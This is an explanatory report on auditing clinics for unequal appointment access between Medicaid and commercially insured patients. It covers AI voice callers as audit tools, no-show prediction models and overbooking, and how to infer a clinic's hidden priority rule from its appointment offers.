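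Disclosing that the caller is an AI may harm an audit less than auditors fear. The AI company Upfirst analysed 450,702 calls to 503 AI receptionists and found about 20% fewer hang-ups when the receptionist disclosed that it was an AI, according to Mint's *AI customer service enters next phase*. However, businesses that disclose may differ in other ways, and the people hanging up were customers, not clinic staff. Whether an audit caller must disclose is partly a legal question, covered later.

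Staff will also get more calls from AI assistants booking for real patients. Google announced on 17 November 2026 that its Gemini assistant can phone businesses for users (Rosenberg, 2026, *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*). Zocdoc now lets patients' AI agents book through its service, although much of the industry remains wary (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). An audit caller that introduces itself as a patient's assistant could soon seem ordinary. The audit would then measure how clinics treat patients who use assistants, which may differ from how they treat patients who make their own calls.

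### When hang-ups distort the gap

Suppose 30% of schedulers hang up as soon as they notice the synthetic voice, before the caller has named a plan. The Medicaid and commercial calls are identical up to that point, so insurance can't have caused the hang-ups, and both groups lose about the same share of calls. If the hang-ups are otherwise random, the auditor can drop those calls and still measure the gap correctly, though less precisely. With one call per clinic, the confidence interval widens by about 20% (1/√0.7). With paired calls, a pair is usable only if neither call ends in a hang-up. That happens 49% of the time if hang-ups are independent (0.7²), so the interval widens by about 43%.

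The gap goes wrong under other conditions, as these invented cases show.

| What happens | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of calls end early at random, and the auditor drops them | 25 points | 25 points |
| 30% of calls end early at random, and the auditor counts them as refusals | 25 points | 17.5 points |
| 30% of clinics hang up on every AI caller; their gap is 45 points and the other clinics' is 15 | 24 points | 15 points |
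| Schedulers hang up after hearing the plan, on 30% of Medicaid calls and 10% of commercial calls | 30 points | 17.5 points |

In the third case, the audit loses the same number of calls for both payers but misses the clinics with the largest gap, so its result is correct only for clinics that will talk to an AI.

The last case assumes that a human caller would get an offer in 80% of commercial calls and 50% of Medicaid calls, and that every hang-up replaces a refusal. Excluding the hang-ups raises the offer rates to 80/90 = 89% and 50/70 = 71%. Counting them as refusals would be correct here but wrong in the second case. Auditors should therefore record when each hang-up occurs, publish the hang-up rate for each payer, and separately report hang-ups that came after the caller named a plan.

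### Errors by the caller, and systems that block it

An AI caller can mishear the scheduler, and may do so more often with some accents. In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney (2025) had an AI agent interview eight people, mostly members of their own research group, five times each. The software got 6.4% of words wrong for the five native English speakers and 9.6% for the three non-native speakers. The difference came entirely from one non-native speaker, whose error rate was 19.7%. The other two averaged 4.6%.

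Pairing gives some protection against bias from transcription errors, because the scheduler's accent will often be the same in both calls to a clinic. It doesn't protect an audit that compares English with Spanish calls. If the software transcribes one language less accurately, the auditor could mistake its errors for unequal treatment by the clinic.

An AI caller may also depart from its script. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark in which AI callers test voice agents, the callers sometimes skipped a request, supplied a figure they should have asked for, or hung up while waiting. The researchers removed 305 such calls, about 7% of the roughly 4,300 implied by the completion rates published before and after all exclusions.

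AI callers will probably have trouble with unexpected questions. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven evaluators scored recorded sales calls without knowing which an AI had made. The AI matched human agents in introductions and explaining the product but did worse when customers objected. Revising its instructions and model closed much of the gap, which is a good reason to run pilot calls.

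Some organisations refuse AI callers. The insurer Fidelis Care (2026) told doctors' offices in July that its call centre couldn't accept calls from AI or other automated systems. In response to unapproved bots, Cigna Healthcare began disconnecting callers who gave neither an identifying number nor a reason for the call (*Update to our interactive voice response (IVR) phone system*, 2026). Infinitus says insurers accept its calls partly because it always uses the same number and shares its expected call volumes in advance. A covert auditor can't do either without revealing the study.

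These rules apply to insurers' lines, and clinics have less reason to block software that may be calling for a new patient.

Finally, the AI caller may reach another machine. The beer-price agent got stuck in a hotel chain's automated phone system. Auditors should limit repeated exchanges and have a person redial when a call fails this way. They should report these calls separately, because a human patient might have got through.

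### Coding the transcripts

Language models can code simple answers well. Kaiyrbekov and colleagues asked 33 multiple-choice or numerical questions in each interview, and OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered the right answers from the transcripts 98% of the time, despite errors in 7.7% of the words. They ran the model five times on each transcript and took the most common answer. Identifying whether a clinic offered a date, and which one, is a similar task, although schedulers may offer several dates or withdraw one.

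Even a small error rate shrinks the gap if it is the same for both payers:

measured gap = true gap × (share of offers coded correctly + share of refusals coded correctly − 1)

With 98% accuracy on both, a 25-point gap becomes 25 × 0.96 = 24 points. At 90%, it falls to 20.

Judgments about how a call went are less reliable. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 242 customer-service conversations. The models' scores for how efficiently a conversation proceeded were close to the human scores. Their scores for whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite a speech recognition error were much higher, at about 4 to 9 times the human scores in telecom calls. Human reviewers also disagreed most on that measure, relative to the size of their scores. Newer models may do better, but an auditor shouldn't let a model alone decide whether a confused call ended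 in a usable appointment.

The auditor should remove the plan's name from the transcript before the model codes it, so that the coding can't depend on the payer. People should then recode a random sample from each payer. If they check 150 calls per payer and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2%. They can also check suspicious calls, but should leave those out of the estimate. *VAmoS Part Deux* notes that its own check of 228 calls can't give an unbiased error rate, because much of it targeted suspected errors.

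### A study that would validate AI callers

There is still no direct comparison of human and AI callers at the same clinics. Each clinic would get four calls, two from humans and two from AIs, with one caller of each type reporting commercial insurance and the other Medicaid. The auditor would randomise the order and leave at least two weeks between calls. Several people and several synthetic voices should take part, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual voice. Every caller would use the same answer sheet, and the AI would follow the same rule on disclosing that it is an AI as in the real audit.

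The main result is the difference between two gaps:

Δ = (AI commercial − AI Medicaid) − (human commercial − human Medicaid)

If clinics offer appointments to AI callers less often than to human callers, by the same number of percentage points for both payers, Δ is zero. AI callers could then measure the insurance gap, but not the offer rates real patients face.

Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small study would rarely find one. The auditor should instead set a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and accept AI callers only if the 90% interval for Δ lies wholly within it. In the previous section's invented audit, the result of a single pair varied around its clinic's true gap with a variance of 0.24. If that holds for both kinds of caller, and each clinic's true gap is the same for both, the clinic's gap cancels out and Δ has a variance of 0.48 per clinic.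 For a margin *m*, the number of clinics is

n ≈ 8.6 × 0.48 / m²

A margin of 10 points requires about 410 clinics and 1,640 calls, half of them made by people. This gives an 80% chance of passing if AI callers truly make no difference to the gap. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,650 clinics. With only 50 clinics, the 95% interval would extend 19 points to each side.

Four similar calls could make staff suspicious, as four emails probably did in the mortgage experiment described earlier. Because the calls are made in random order, the analyst can repeat the comparison using only the first call to each clinic, before staff have heard any others. That estimate will be much less precise, but a large difference from the main result would suggest that staff had detected the study.

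The study should also compare the dates offered, the questions asked and the transfers. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people used Amazon's shopping assistant, and AI agents with matching profiles then repeated their tasks. The agents mostly matched the people on whether to buy, but only about 2% of pairs chose the same product. Similarly, AI callers could be offered appointments as often as human callers, but on different dates.

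Blind coders should classify all four calls from written transcripts with any mention of AI removed. Clinics whose own software answers the phone need a separate analysis, since an AI caller may fail there for different reasons than with a receptionist. Passing the test would validate only the version of the caller tested, so the auditor should rerun a smaller set of matched human and AI calls after any major change to the model, voice or script.

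## No-show prediction and overbooking

An audit usually ends when the clinic offers a slot, whether a person or software places the call. A Medicaid patient can get the same date as a commercially insured patient and still wait longer at the clinic, because the clinic has also given their slot to someone else. Clinics that overbook can use a no-show model to choose which patients share a slot.

### What the model predicts, and from what

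Developers train a no-show model on past appointments, each marked as kept or missed. Epic, a records system that many American hospitals use, includes one such model. More than 142 health care organisations use the model, according to *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025).

*Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* (Blalock, Corona and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to the second version of Epic's no-show model. They include the patient's age, marital status, substance use, insurance type, and history of missed appointments, hospital stays and emergency visits. They also include the appointment's specialty, visit type and lead time (the number of days between booking and visit). The model combines these into a single percentage. Epic keeps the weights secret,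 so outsiders can't tell how much Medicaid coverage raises or lowers a patient's score.

Insurance helps predict missed visits. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,614 patients of joint replacement clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Among them, 14.2% of Medicaid patients missed their most recent appointment, compared with 5.2% of privately insured patients. The odds of a no-show were 2.69 times as high for Medicaid patients as for everyone else. After adjustment for earlier missed visits, diagnoses, appointment confirmation and other traits, the ratio fell to 1.36.

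Much of the link between Medicaid and missed visits therefore overlaps with other information in the record, which a model can use even without an insurance field. But the adjustment may remove too much of the link, because it included the copay, the fee a patient owes at the visit. Medicaid members usually owe little or nothing, so the copay partly indicates insurance status.

Other clinics show a similar pattern. At a practice for adolescents and young adults, publicly insured patients missed 27.6% of appointments, compared with 16.2% for privately insured patients, according to *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments*. *Prediction without intervention*, an October 2026 article on fifteen years of no-show models, lists insurance type among the predictors that recur across studies, along with previous no-shows, lead time, distance and age.

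Some proxies are associated with more missed visits at one clinic and fewer at another. At the San Francisco hospital that Blalock and colleagues studied, about 42% of English speakers missed their endoscopy, compared with 23% of patients who preferred another language. At UCLA, patients who needed an interpreter missed more visits than others (10.6% against 6.6%). An auditor therefore can't assume that a trait associated with missed visits at one clinic will raise the no-show score at another.

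A missed visit is also weaker evidence about a patient than a no-show score may imply. When the University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments, the most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing they had an appointment.

### Why the riskiest patients share slots

Scheduling software needs a way to compare one possible timetable with another. LaGanga and Lawrence (2005), in *Clinical Appointment Scheduling*, trace the usual method back to studies from 1952 that added up patients' waits and doctors' idle time, each with its own weight. Current versions include overtime as well:

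schedule cost = *a* × waiting-room time + *b* × idle time + *c* × overtime

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express how much a minute of each matters to the clinic. The software then looks for the timetable with the lowest expected weighted total.

Suppose two patients share a 20-minute slot and each has a 30% chance of not coming. A patient who comes finds the other one there 70% of the time, and the doctor sees that patient second in half of those cases. The expected extra wait is

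0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7 minutes.

A patient booked alone has no expected extra wait. A patient who shares a slot has a 35% chance of waiting 20 extra minutes and a 65% chance of no extra wait, for an average of 7 minutes.

Suppose the clinic has three slots for four patients, two with a 10% risk of missing the visit and two with a 30% risk, so two of them have to share a slot. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that if both come, the doctor sees the second during a break straight afterwards, so nobody else has to wait.

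| Patients who share | Chance that both come | Expected waiting | Expected idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two with 10% risk | 81% | 16.2 minutes | 12.2 minutes |
| One of each | 63% | 12.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| The two with 30% risk | 49% | 9.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

The lost break counts as overtime, and in each row this overtime equals the expected waiting. Putting the two riskiest patients together therefore minimizes all three parts of the formula, so the software would choose that pairing however the parts are weighted. The formula adds up everyone's minutes without accounting for which patients have to wait.

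Most timetables have no break in which to catch up, so when two patients booked into the same slot both come, the patients after them are delayed too. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes a clinic with four half-hour slots and five patients, three at high risk of not showing up and two at low risk. The most efficient timetable puts two high-risk patients in one slot and the third in the next. If the first two both come, one of them waits half an hour and the third is delayed too. One low-risk patient never waits, and the other waits only if all three high-risk patients come.

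### A gap without insurance as an input

Suppose a clinic's scheduling software has no insurance field and predicts no-shows only from whether a patient missed a visit in the past year. It puts every patient who missed one into shared slots like the one above. If 30% of the Medicaid patients and 15% of the commercially insured patients who come for a visit have missed one in the past year, the average extra wait is 0.30 × 7 = 2.1 minutes for Medicaid patients, twice the roughly 1 minute for commercially insured patients.

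A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily remove this gap. Medical Economics' *Can AI predict no-shows before they happen?* (2025) reports on a Penn State model, built from more than 1.1 million appointments, that showed no significant bias by sex or race in its performance. But a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still assign higher no-show risks to the group that misses more visits. If the clinic double-books the slots of high-risk patients, that group still waits longer.

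Lead time was the strongest predictor in the Penn State model, especially when it exceeded 60 days. If a clinic offers Medicaid patients later dates, their predicted risk therefore rises and they become more likely to share a slot. This effect must vary between clinics, because at UCLA the average lead time was only six days longer for missed visits than for kept ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

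### The UCSF case of 2020

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) considered using Epic's model for overbooking. Sara Murray, a physician and informatics executive there, said that UCSF lost about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year to missed visits, according to HealthLeaders. But her team found that the model could use ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class, the category that records how a patient pays. In January 2020, Murray and two colleagues warned in a case study that overbooking on this basis could divert care from already disadvantaged patients.

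The team rebuilt the model using only features of the appointment and the patient's earlier no-shows. Murray said it performed about as well as Epic's, so the personal details added little at UCSF. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that the rebuilt model could still be biased, because a patient may have missed earlier visits when an employer wouldn't give them time off.

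UCSF used the score to offer reminders, outreach and rides, and decided not to use it for overbooking. No-shows in 12 departments fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before, but there was no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

### Removing the gap by changing the objective

UCSF avoided unequal waits by keeping the no-show score out of booking. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, asked whether a clinic could overbook according to no-show risk without making some groups wait longer. In their data from a large specialty clinic, Black patients had a higher no-show risk than other patients, and standard scheduling methods made them wait about 30% longer.

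The researchers tried several remedies, whose results Shanklin and colleagues later compared.

| Method | Gap in waiting-room time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions and objective | about 30% | none |
| Same predicted risk for everyone | none | 14% |
| No socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Protect the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Protect the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

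Dropping inputs such as postcode, marital status and employment left about a third of the gap, because the history of missed visits still reflected race. The last method worked best. It kept the accurate predictions and changed only the objective, from minimising all patients' total waiting time to minimising that of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. The small trade-off is plausible because a clinic has many patients with similar scores, so it can often swap a Black patient in a shared slot with a non-Black patient of about the same risk. These results come from experiments with the clinic's data and don't show how the method would perform in daily use.

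Samorani's team didn't test insurance, but INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) notes that the method could apply to other groups, including groups defined by socio-economic status. A clinic could use it to minimise Medicaid patients' waits, but its scheduling software would then need to include each patient's insurance. An auditor who finds an insurance field there therefore can't assume that the clinic uses it against Medicaid patients.

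### Tests of Epic's score since then

Murray said that Epic had improved its model after UCSF's review. The inputs that Blalock and colleagues list for the second version include insurance type but not ethnicity, religion or body mass index.

Independent tests of the score have had mixed results. Epic reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71 to 0.81, according to *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV*. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who missed a visit scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Agovi and colleagues tested the first version on 92,457 primary care patients in a Texas health system for people with low incomes or no insurance, and found an AUC of 0.58.

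The Texas scores were also too extreme, overestimating no-show risk for patients with high scores and underestimating it for those with low scores. If a clinic double-books two patients with a predicted risk of 50% each but a true risk of 30%, it expects both to come 25% of the time, but both will come 49% of the time.

For Black patients as a group, the predicted no-show rate was about 14% lower than the actual rate. A clinic that used the score to offer help to high-risk patients would therefore miss some Black patients who need it, while a clinic that used it to overbook would put fewer Black patients in shared slots than it would with an accurate score.

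Blalock and colleagues found a different error in 2026. Of 4,658 patients at one San Francisco hospital, 32.1% missed their endoscopy, far more than Epic's score predicted. Their fitted line was

actual no-show rate = 1.30 × score + 16 percentage points,

so patients with a score of 20% missed about 42% of visits. The match between score and no-show rate looks very strong (R² = 0.87), but the researchers calculated it after grouping patients with the same score. It shows that groups with higher scores miss more visits on average, but not how well the score separates individual patients. A hospital that adjusted the score to its own no-show rate could still use it to plan how many patients to book.

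Neither study compares the score's errors by insurance. The San Francisco study could hardly have done so, since nearly all the hospital's patients had Medicare or subsidised coverage such as Medicaid. The studies therefore leave open whether the score overstates or understates the no-show risk of Medicaid patients compared with commercial patients, which is the question that matters most for an insurance audit.

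Researchers are still developing overbooking software. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) describes a system that books a patient alone, double-books them or rejects their request, based partly on their predicted no-show risk. Its goals are to fill slots, avoid clashes and keep expected attendance near one patient per slot. None of these goals concerns fairness between groups, and the model leaves out waiting-room time. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* also recommends using its children's no-show model for strategic double-booking. These papers don't show how many clinics use no-show scores to overbook.

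### What overbooking gives patients, and other uses of a score

*Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that when patients miss visits, others may have been turned away for slots that then go unused. Suppose a clinic has 100 slots and each patient has a 30% chance of not coming. With one patient per slot, the doctors see 70 people on average. If the clinic double-books 20 of the slots, they see 84, but in about 10 slots both patients come, and either someone waits 20 minutes or the doctor has to hurry. Most people would probably accept that risk to get a visit weeks earlier.

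This argument is strongest at clinics with many no-shows, which often serve many Medicaid patients. Banning overbooking there could reduce visits for the people the ban was meant to protect. But clinics can benefit from overbooking without making the same patients do most of the waiting, and Samorani's results suggest that a clinic can spread the waits more evenly with little loss of efficiency.

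The score is less likely to harm patients when a clinic uses it to offer help. In the UCLA study, the 20% of patients with the highest scores accounted for about 60% of no-shows, but four in five of these patients still came. A needless reminder call takes a few minutes of staff time. If the clinic put two high-risk patients in the same slot, both would come about 64% of the time. Alananzeh and colleagues recommend using such scores for outreach and warn against using them to restrict access.

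Phoning patients with a high predicted risk of missing their appointments can reduce no-shows. *Prediction without intervention* cites a review of eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, in which a model selected the patients to help. Across the three trials of targeted phone calls, the no-show rate was a median of 39% lower among patients who got the calls. If a call cut a patient's risk from 30% to 18%, the clinic would also have less reason to double-book that slot.

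In a 2022 trial, MetroHealth in Cleveland called patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15% and offered transport or a video visit to those who couldn't travel. Black patients who got calls had a no-show rate 36% lower than Black patients who didn't, according to TechTarget. Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers helped run the trial, also reports that the calls particularly helped Black patients.

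However, phone calls don't necessarily close the no-show gap between publicly and privately insured patients. After the practice for adolescents and young adults introduced personal calls, the no-show rate fell from 27.6% to 25.2% for publicly insured patients and from 16.2% to 14.2% for privately insured ones, leaving the gap at about 11 percentage points.

### Why a booking audit misses the extra wait

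The invented patients in a paired-profile test are new to the clinic, so neither the Medicaid caller nor the commercial caller has missed visits on record. The test therefore removes the difference in attendance history that would put more real Medicaid patients into shared slots. Auditors can vary a caller's address or language, but they can't add past missed appointments to the clinic's records.

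If the no-show model uses insurance as an input, the two callers may get different scores, but the audit will probably still miss the effect. The receptionist might offer both callers 10:20 on Thursday without mentioning that another patient has the same time, and the auditor would record equal offers and equal waits in days. The clinic may also add the second patient later, after the auditor has cancelled. Agovi and colleagues used scores from three to seven days before the visit, and an auditor would usually have cancelled the simulated patient's booking long before then.

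Above all, the caller never attends, so the audit can't measure waiting-room time. If a system rejected requests from high-risk patients, as Amalina and An's system can, the effect would be easier to detect because the refusal comes at booking. But an audit using callers without a history would still measure only the part of the effect that comes from insurance and the other details they give.

### Records and tests that could reveal it

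The best evidence on waiting-room delays comes from time stamps of real visits. In *Outpatient Office Wait Times And Quality Of Care For Medicaid Patients*, Oostrom, Einav and Finkelstein used them to measure how long patients waited past their scheduled start in 21 million visits. The median wait was 4.6 minutes for Medicaid patients and 4.1 for privately insured patients, and 18% of Medicaid patients waited more than 20 minutes, compared with 16.3% of privately insured patients, as Lagasse reported for Healthcare Finance News. News reports also said that Medicaid patients were 20% more likely to wait that long, but these percentages imply a difference of only about 10%, so the higher figure must come from a different comparison.

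Much of the difference arose because Medicaid patients saw different doctors. Among patients of the same doctor, Medicaid patients waited 5% longer, or roughly 12 seconds on a wait of about four minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The study appeared in 2017, so it is weak evidence about current software, but it suggests that unequal overbooking within practices wasn't a large problem on average at the time. The average could still hide long waits at the few clinics that overbook heavily.

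An auditor testing whether overbooking causes a gap in waiting times needs each patient's insurance, appointment time, arrival time and the time the doctor started the visit. The auditor also needs the number of patients booked into that slot and the one before. Suppose patients wait an average of 12 minutes in shared slots and 5 minutes in others, whatever their insurance. If 30% of Medicaid patients and 15% of commercial patients share slots, their average waits are 7.1 and about 6.1 minutes, and the allocation of slots explains the whole difference. If Medicaid patients also wait longer within each kind of slot, something else must contribute. The auditor should count patients who leave before seeing the doctor separately, because they have no complete wait to measure.

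The auditor also needs the no-show score the clinic had when it assigned the slot. If Medicaid patients share slots more often than commercial patients with the same score, the score can't be the whole explanation. If the rates are equal, the next step is to find out what produced the scores. The clinic or its vendor can copy real records into a test system, change only the insurance and recalculate the scores. Any change shows that the model uses insurance directly, but the model may still use proxies for insurance if the scores stay the same. To look for proxies, the auditor can compare average scores by payer, then check how much of the difference remains when the model ignores earlier no-shows or lead time.

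The test system can also build the same day's schedule under several objectives, as Samorani and colleagues did, and compare waits by payer. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani's co-author Shannon Harris says a clinic can check its scheduling for gaps by any demographic or socio-economic factor.

Outsiders without access to records could ask real patients to note when they arrived and when the doctor saw them, but this would reveal only large gaps. If waits have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a study needs about 880 patients per payer for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-minute difference, and about 88,000 per payer to detect a 12-second difference. An auditor could instead create a no-show history by booking visits under an invented name and missing them, but each missed visit would waste a slot that a real patient could have used.

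## What outcomes can show about a hidden priority rule

An auditor who finds a gap between payers usually wants to know the priority rule behind it, meaning whatever decides which patient gets which slot. The rule could be a written policy, a calendar setting, a no-show score or an instruction to an AI model. An outcome audit records only what the patient says and what the clinic offers, so the auditor has to infer the rule from the offers.

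### One gap fits many rules

An offer depends on the patient's profile, on the state of the calendar at that moment, and on chance:

offer = R(profile, calendar, chance)

R is the unknown rule that determines whether a caller is offered an appointment, given the caller's profile, the calendar and chance. The auditor chooses the profile but sees little of the calendar. Chance includes which receptionist answers and the randomness in an AI agent's replies. To get the offer rate for each profile, R's results are averaged over many calendars and chance events. The gap is the difference between two of these averages, and very different rules can have the same averages.

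Suppose clinics offer a visit to 80% of commercial callers and 50% of Medicaid callers. At least five rules could produce that 30-point gap.

- Refusal of a payer: three in eight clinics never take Medicaid patients, and the others treat both payers alike (5/8 × 80% = 50%).
- A fixed quota: every clinic caps its Medicaid slots, and they have run out in three of every eight cases where a commercial caller would get an offer.
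- Ranking by expected payment: every clinic takes anyone while it has plenty of slots, but keeps the last few for patients who bring in more money.
- Ranking by no-show risk: every clinic keeps its last few slots for patients whom a model expects to turn up, and Medicaid coverage raises the predicted risk.
- A plan-network restriction: three in eight clinics have no contract with the caller's Medicaid plan, but would see members of another one.

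How much the gap varies across clinics is a first clue to the hidden rule. If three in eight clinics refuse Medicaid, the gap is 80 points at those clinics and zero at the rest, so the standard deviation is about 39 points. If every clinic applies the same quota, the gap is about 30 points everywhere and the standard deviation is near zero. Two pairs of calls per clinic are enough to estimate this variation.

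*Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) applied the same idea to three experiments with invented job applications. The standard deviation of employers' gaps averaged about twice the mean gap. In the two more recent experiments, most employers barely discriminated and a few discriminated heavily. A similar result for clinics would point towards refusal or a missing contract, but it couldn't show which, because in either case some clinics would take the caller and others wouldn't.

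### What each rule predicts

To tell the possible rules apart, the auditor changes one thing at a time and compares the result with the one expected under each rule. The expected result is obvious for most rules, but working it out for ranking by payment takes some arithmetic.

*Online Advance Admission Scheduling for Services with Customer Preferences* (Wang, Truong and Bank, 2018) models booking software such as MyChart, Epic's patient portal. The clinic earns a "reward" for each booking that depends on the type of patient and the kind of slot, and the software assigns slots to maximise the total reward. The reward could represent medical priority. If it represents money, a simple version of the model is the same problem airlines face when deciding how many seats to hold for passengers who pay more.

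The classic airline rule, which Littlewood published in 1972, is to sell to a low-fare customer only if

low fare ≥ high fare × chance that high-fare customers will fill all the remaining seats.

Suppose a clinic expects an average of five more commercial requests for next week, with the usual random (Poisson) variation. The chance of at least five is 56% and of at least six is 38%, so if Medicaid pays half the commercial fee, the clinic earns most by offering Medicaid patients a slot only while at least six are open. If a Medicaid plan pays 80% of the commercial fee, four open slots are enough. If a clinic ranks patients by payment, the gap between commercial and Medicaid patients should therefore grow as the calendar fills and be smaller for a better-paying Medicaid plan.

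The table gives each rule's predictions for a Medicaid patient.

| Rule | Calendar fills up | Medicaid plan that pays more | Better-paid visit type | Record of missed visits | Place on the waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a payer | No offer, full or empty | Still no offer | Still no offer | No effect | Clinic never calls |
| Fixed quota | Offers stop when Medicaid slots run out | No effect | No effect | No effect | Call comes when a Medicaid slot is free |
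| Ranking by expected payment | Gap grows | More offers | More offers | Somewhat fewer offers | Call comes after better-paying patients |
| Ranking by no-show risk | Gap grows | No effect | No effect, unless the type predicts missed visits | Fewer offers | Call comes after lower-risk patients |
| Plan-network restriction | No offer, full or empty | Depends on the contract, not the fee | Still no offer | No effect | Clinic never calls |

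Under a rule that ranks patients by payment, missed visits matter a little because a patient who doesn't come usually brings in nothing. A patient with a 30% chance of missing the visit brings in about 70% of the fee on average.

In real clinics, a quota and a payment ranking can produce similar offers. A clinic may set a separate quota for each Medicaid plan and give the better-paying plan more slots. It may also use its fees to calculate a quota, such as five slots for commercial patients. Once that number is entered in the calendar, the offers will match those of a payment ranking until fees or demand change.

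The auditor also has to choose the two Medicaid plans carefully. If the clinic contracts with only one of them, a difference in outcomes could come from either the fee or the plan's network status.

### One clinic, test by test

Suppose a clinic's portal asks for the patient's plan and visit type before it shows any slots. The auditor uses one profile and changes only the plan, checking both plans in each pair within seconds of each other. The auditor spreads the pairs over several months because the calendar changes little from one day to the next. The outcome is whether a covered visit is available within 14 days.

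In 40 pairs of readings, the commercial patient gets a slot 36 times and the Medicaid patient 18 times, a gap of 45 percentage points. Those 18 covered slots show that the clinic has a contract with the plan and does not refuse all Medicaid patients. A contract that included only some of the clinic's doctors could still cause a gap, so the auditor checks the doctors' names. Medicaid patients see slots with all four doctors, which rules out that explanation too.

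Next, the auditor splits the same readings by how many slots the portal showed the commercial patient.

| Open slots in the next 14 days | Pairs | Commercial offers | Medicaid offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 20 | 20 (100%) | 17 (85%) | 15 points |
| Fewer than 10 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 1 (5%) | 75 points |

A quota, a ranking by payment and a ranking by no-show risk would each explain this about equally well. It is still a reason for auditors to concentrate on busy days, when there are too few appointments and a rule would have to ration them.

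On 30 further busy days, the auditor adds a second Medicaid plan that the clinic accepts. The first Medicaid plan pays half the commercial fee and the second pays 80%. The commercial patient gets a slot on 24 days, the member of the first Medicaid plan on 2, and the member of the second on 3. If offers rose linearly with the fee, the second plan's member would have had a slot on about half the days. The observed rate is 10%, and the upper limit of its 95% interval is about 27%.

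A clinic that ranks patients by payment might still use one average fee for all of Medicaid. The auditor therefore changes the visit type on another 30 busy days. The Medicaid patient asks for a procedure that brings in $150, and the commercial patient asks for a check-up that brings in $100. Both visits take the same time with the same doctors. The commercial patient gets a slot on 25 days and the Medicaid patient on 2, although ranking by each visit's fee would have favored the Medicaid patient. A rule that gave every Medicaid patient the same low value, whatever the plan or visit, could still explain these results. In practice, such a rule restricts Medicaid slots, whatever the clinic's reason for it.

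The remaining possibilities are a quota on Medicaid patients and a no-show model that uses insurance as an input. Neither depends on fees, and both deny Medicaid patients appointments on busy days. Attendance history would distinguish the two, since a clean record would help a patient only under the no-show model. But the invented patient is new to the clinic, so the audit has no attendance history to vary.

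A waitlist could also distinguish a quota from the no-show model. The auditor would book a Medicaid slot, add one Medicaid patient and one commercially insured patient to the waitlist, then cancel the booking and see whom the clinic calls. The clinic should call the Medicaid patient if it uses a quota and the commercially insured patient if it uses the no-show model. However, real patients would usually be ahead of both on the list, and this clinic keeps no waitlist.

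The three quiet days without a Medicaid offer also don't show which rule the system uses. The quota may have run out early on those days, or the model may have been holding slots for an expected rush of low-risk patients. More observations of the same kind would measure the 75-point gap more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between the two rules.

### Precedents from advertising and ride-hailing

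Researchers who study online advertising have faced the same problem for over a decade. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) built a tool that ran simulated browsers and changed only the gender on Google's ad settings page. The simulated men saw more ads for a career coaching service that promised large salaries. Because the tool assigned gender at random, the setting must have caused the difference, but the researchers couldn't determine whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. They also stress that an experiment that finds no effect doesn't prove there is none.

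In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) learned more about the mechanism by changing one part of an ad at a time. They ran identical Facebook ads for the same target audience with different budgets, and the share of men among viewers fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. Since only the budgets differed, the likely cause was that other advertisers were bidding more for women.

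Researchers made stereotypically male and female ad images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences. Viewers' reactions to the images can't have caused the difference, and automatic image classification probably did. An auditor of bookings could similarly use a form field that the software reads and the receptionist never sees. If the appointment offered still changes with the insurance in that field, the receptionist isn't the cause.

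A platform that shows some job ads mostly to men could argue that more men are qualified for those jobs. To rule out that explanation, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran pairs of ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivery drivers for Domino's (mostly men) and Instacart (mostly women). Facebook still showed the paired ads to different mixes of men and women, but the study found no significant difference on LinkedIn. Comparing two Medicaid plans under contract with the same clinic similarly rules out a missing contract as the explanation for any difference.

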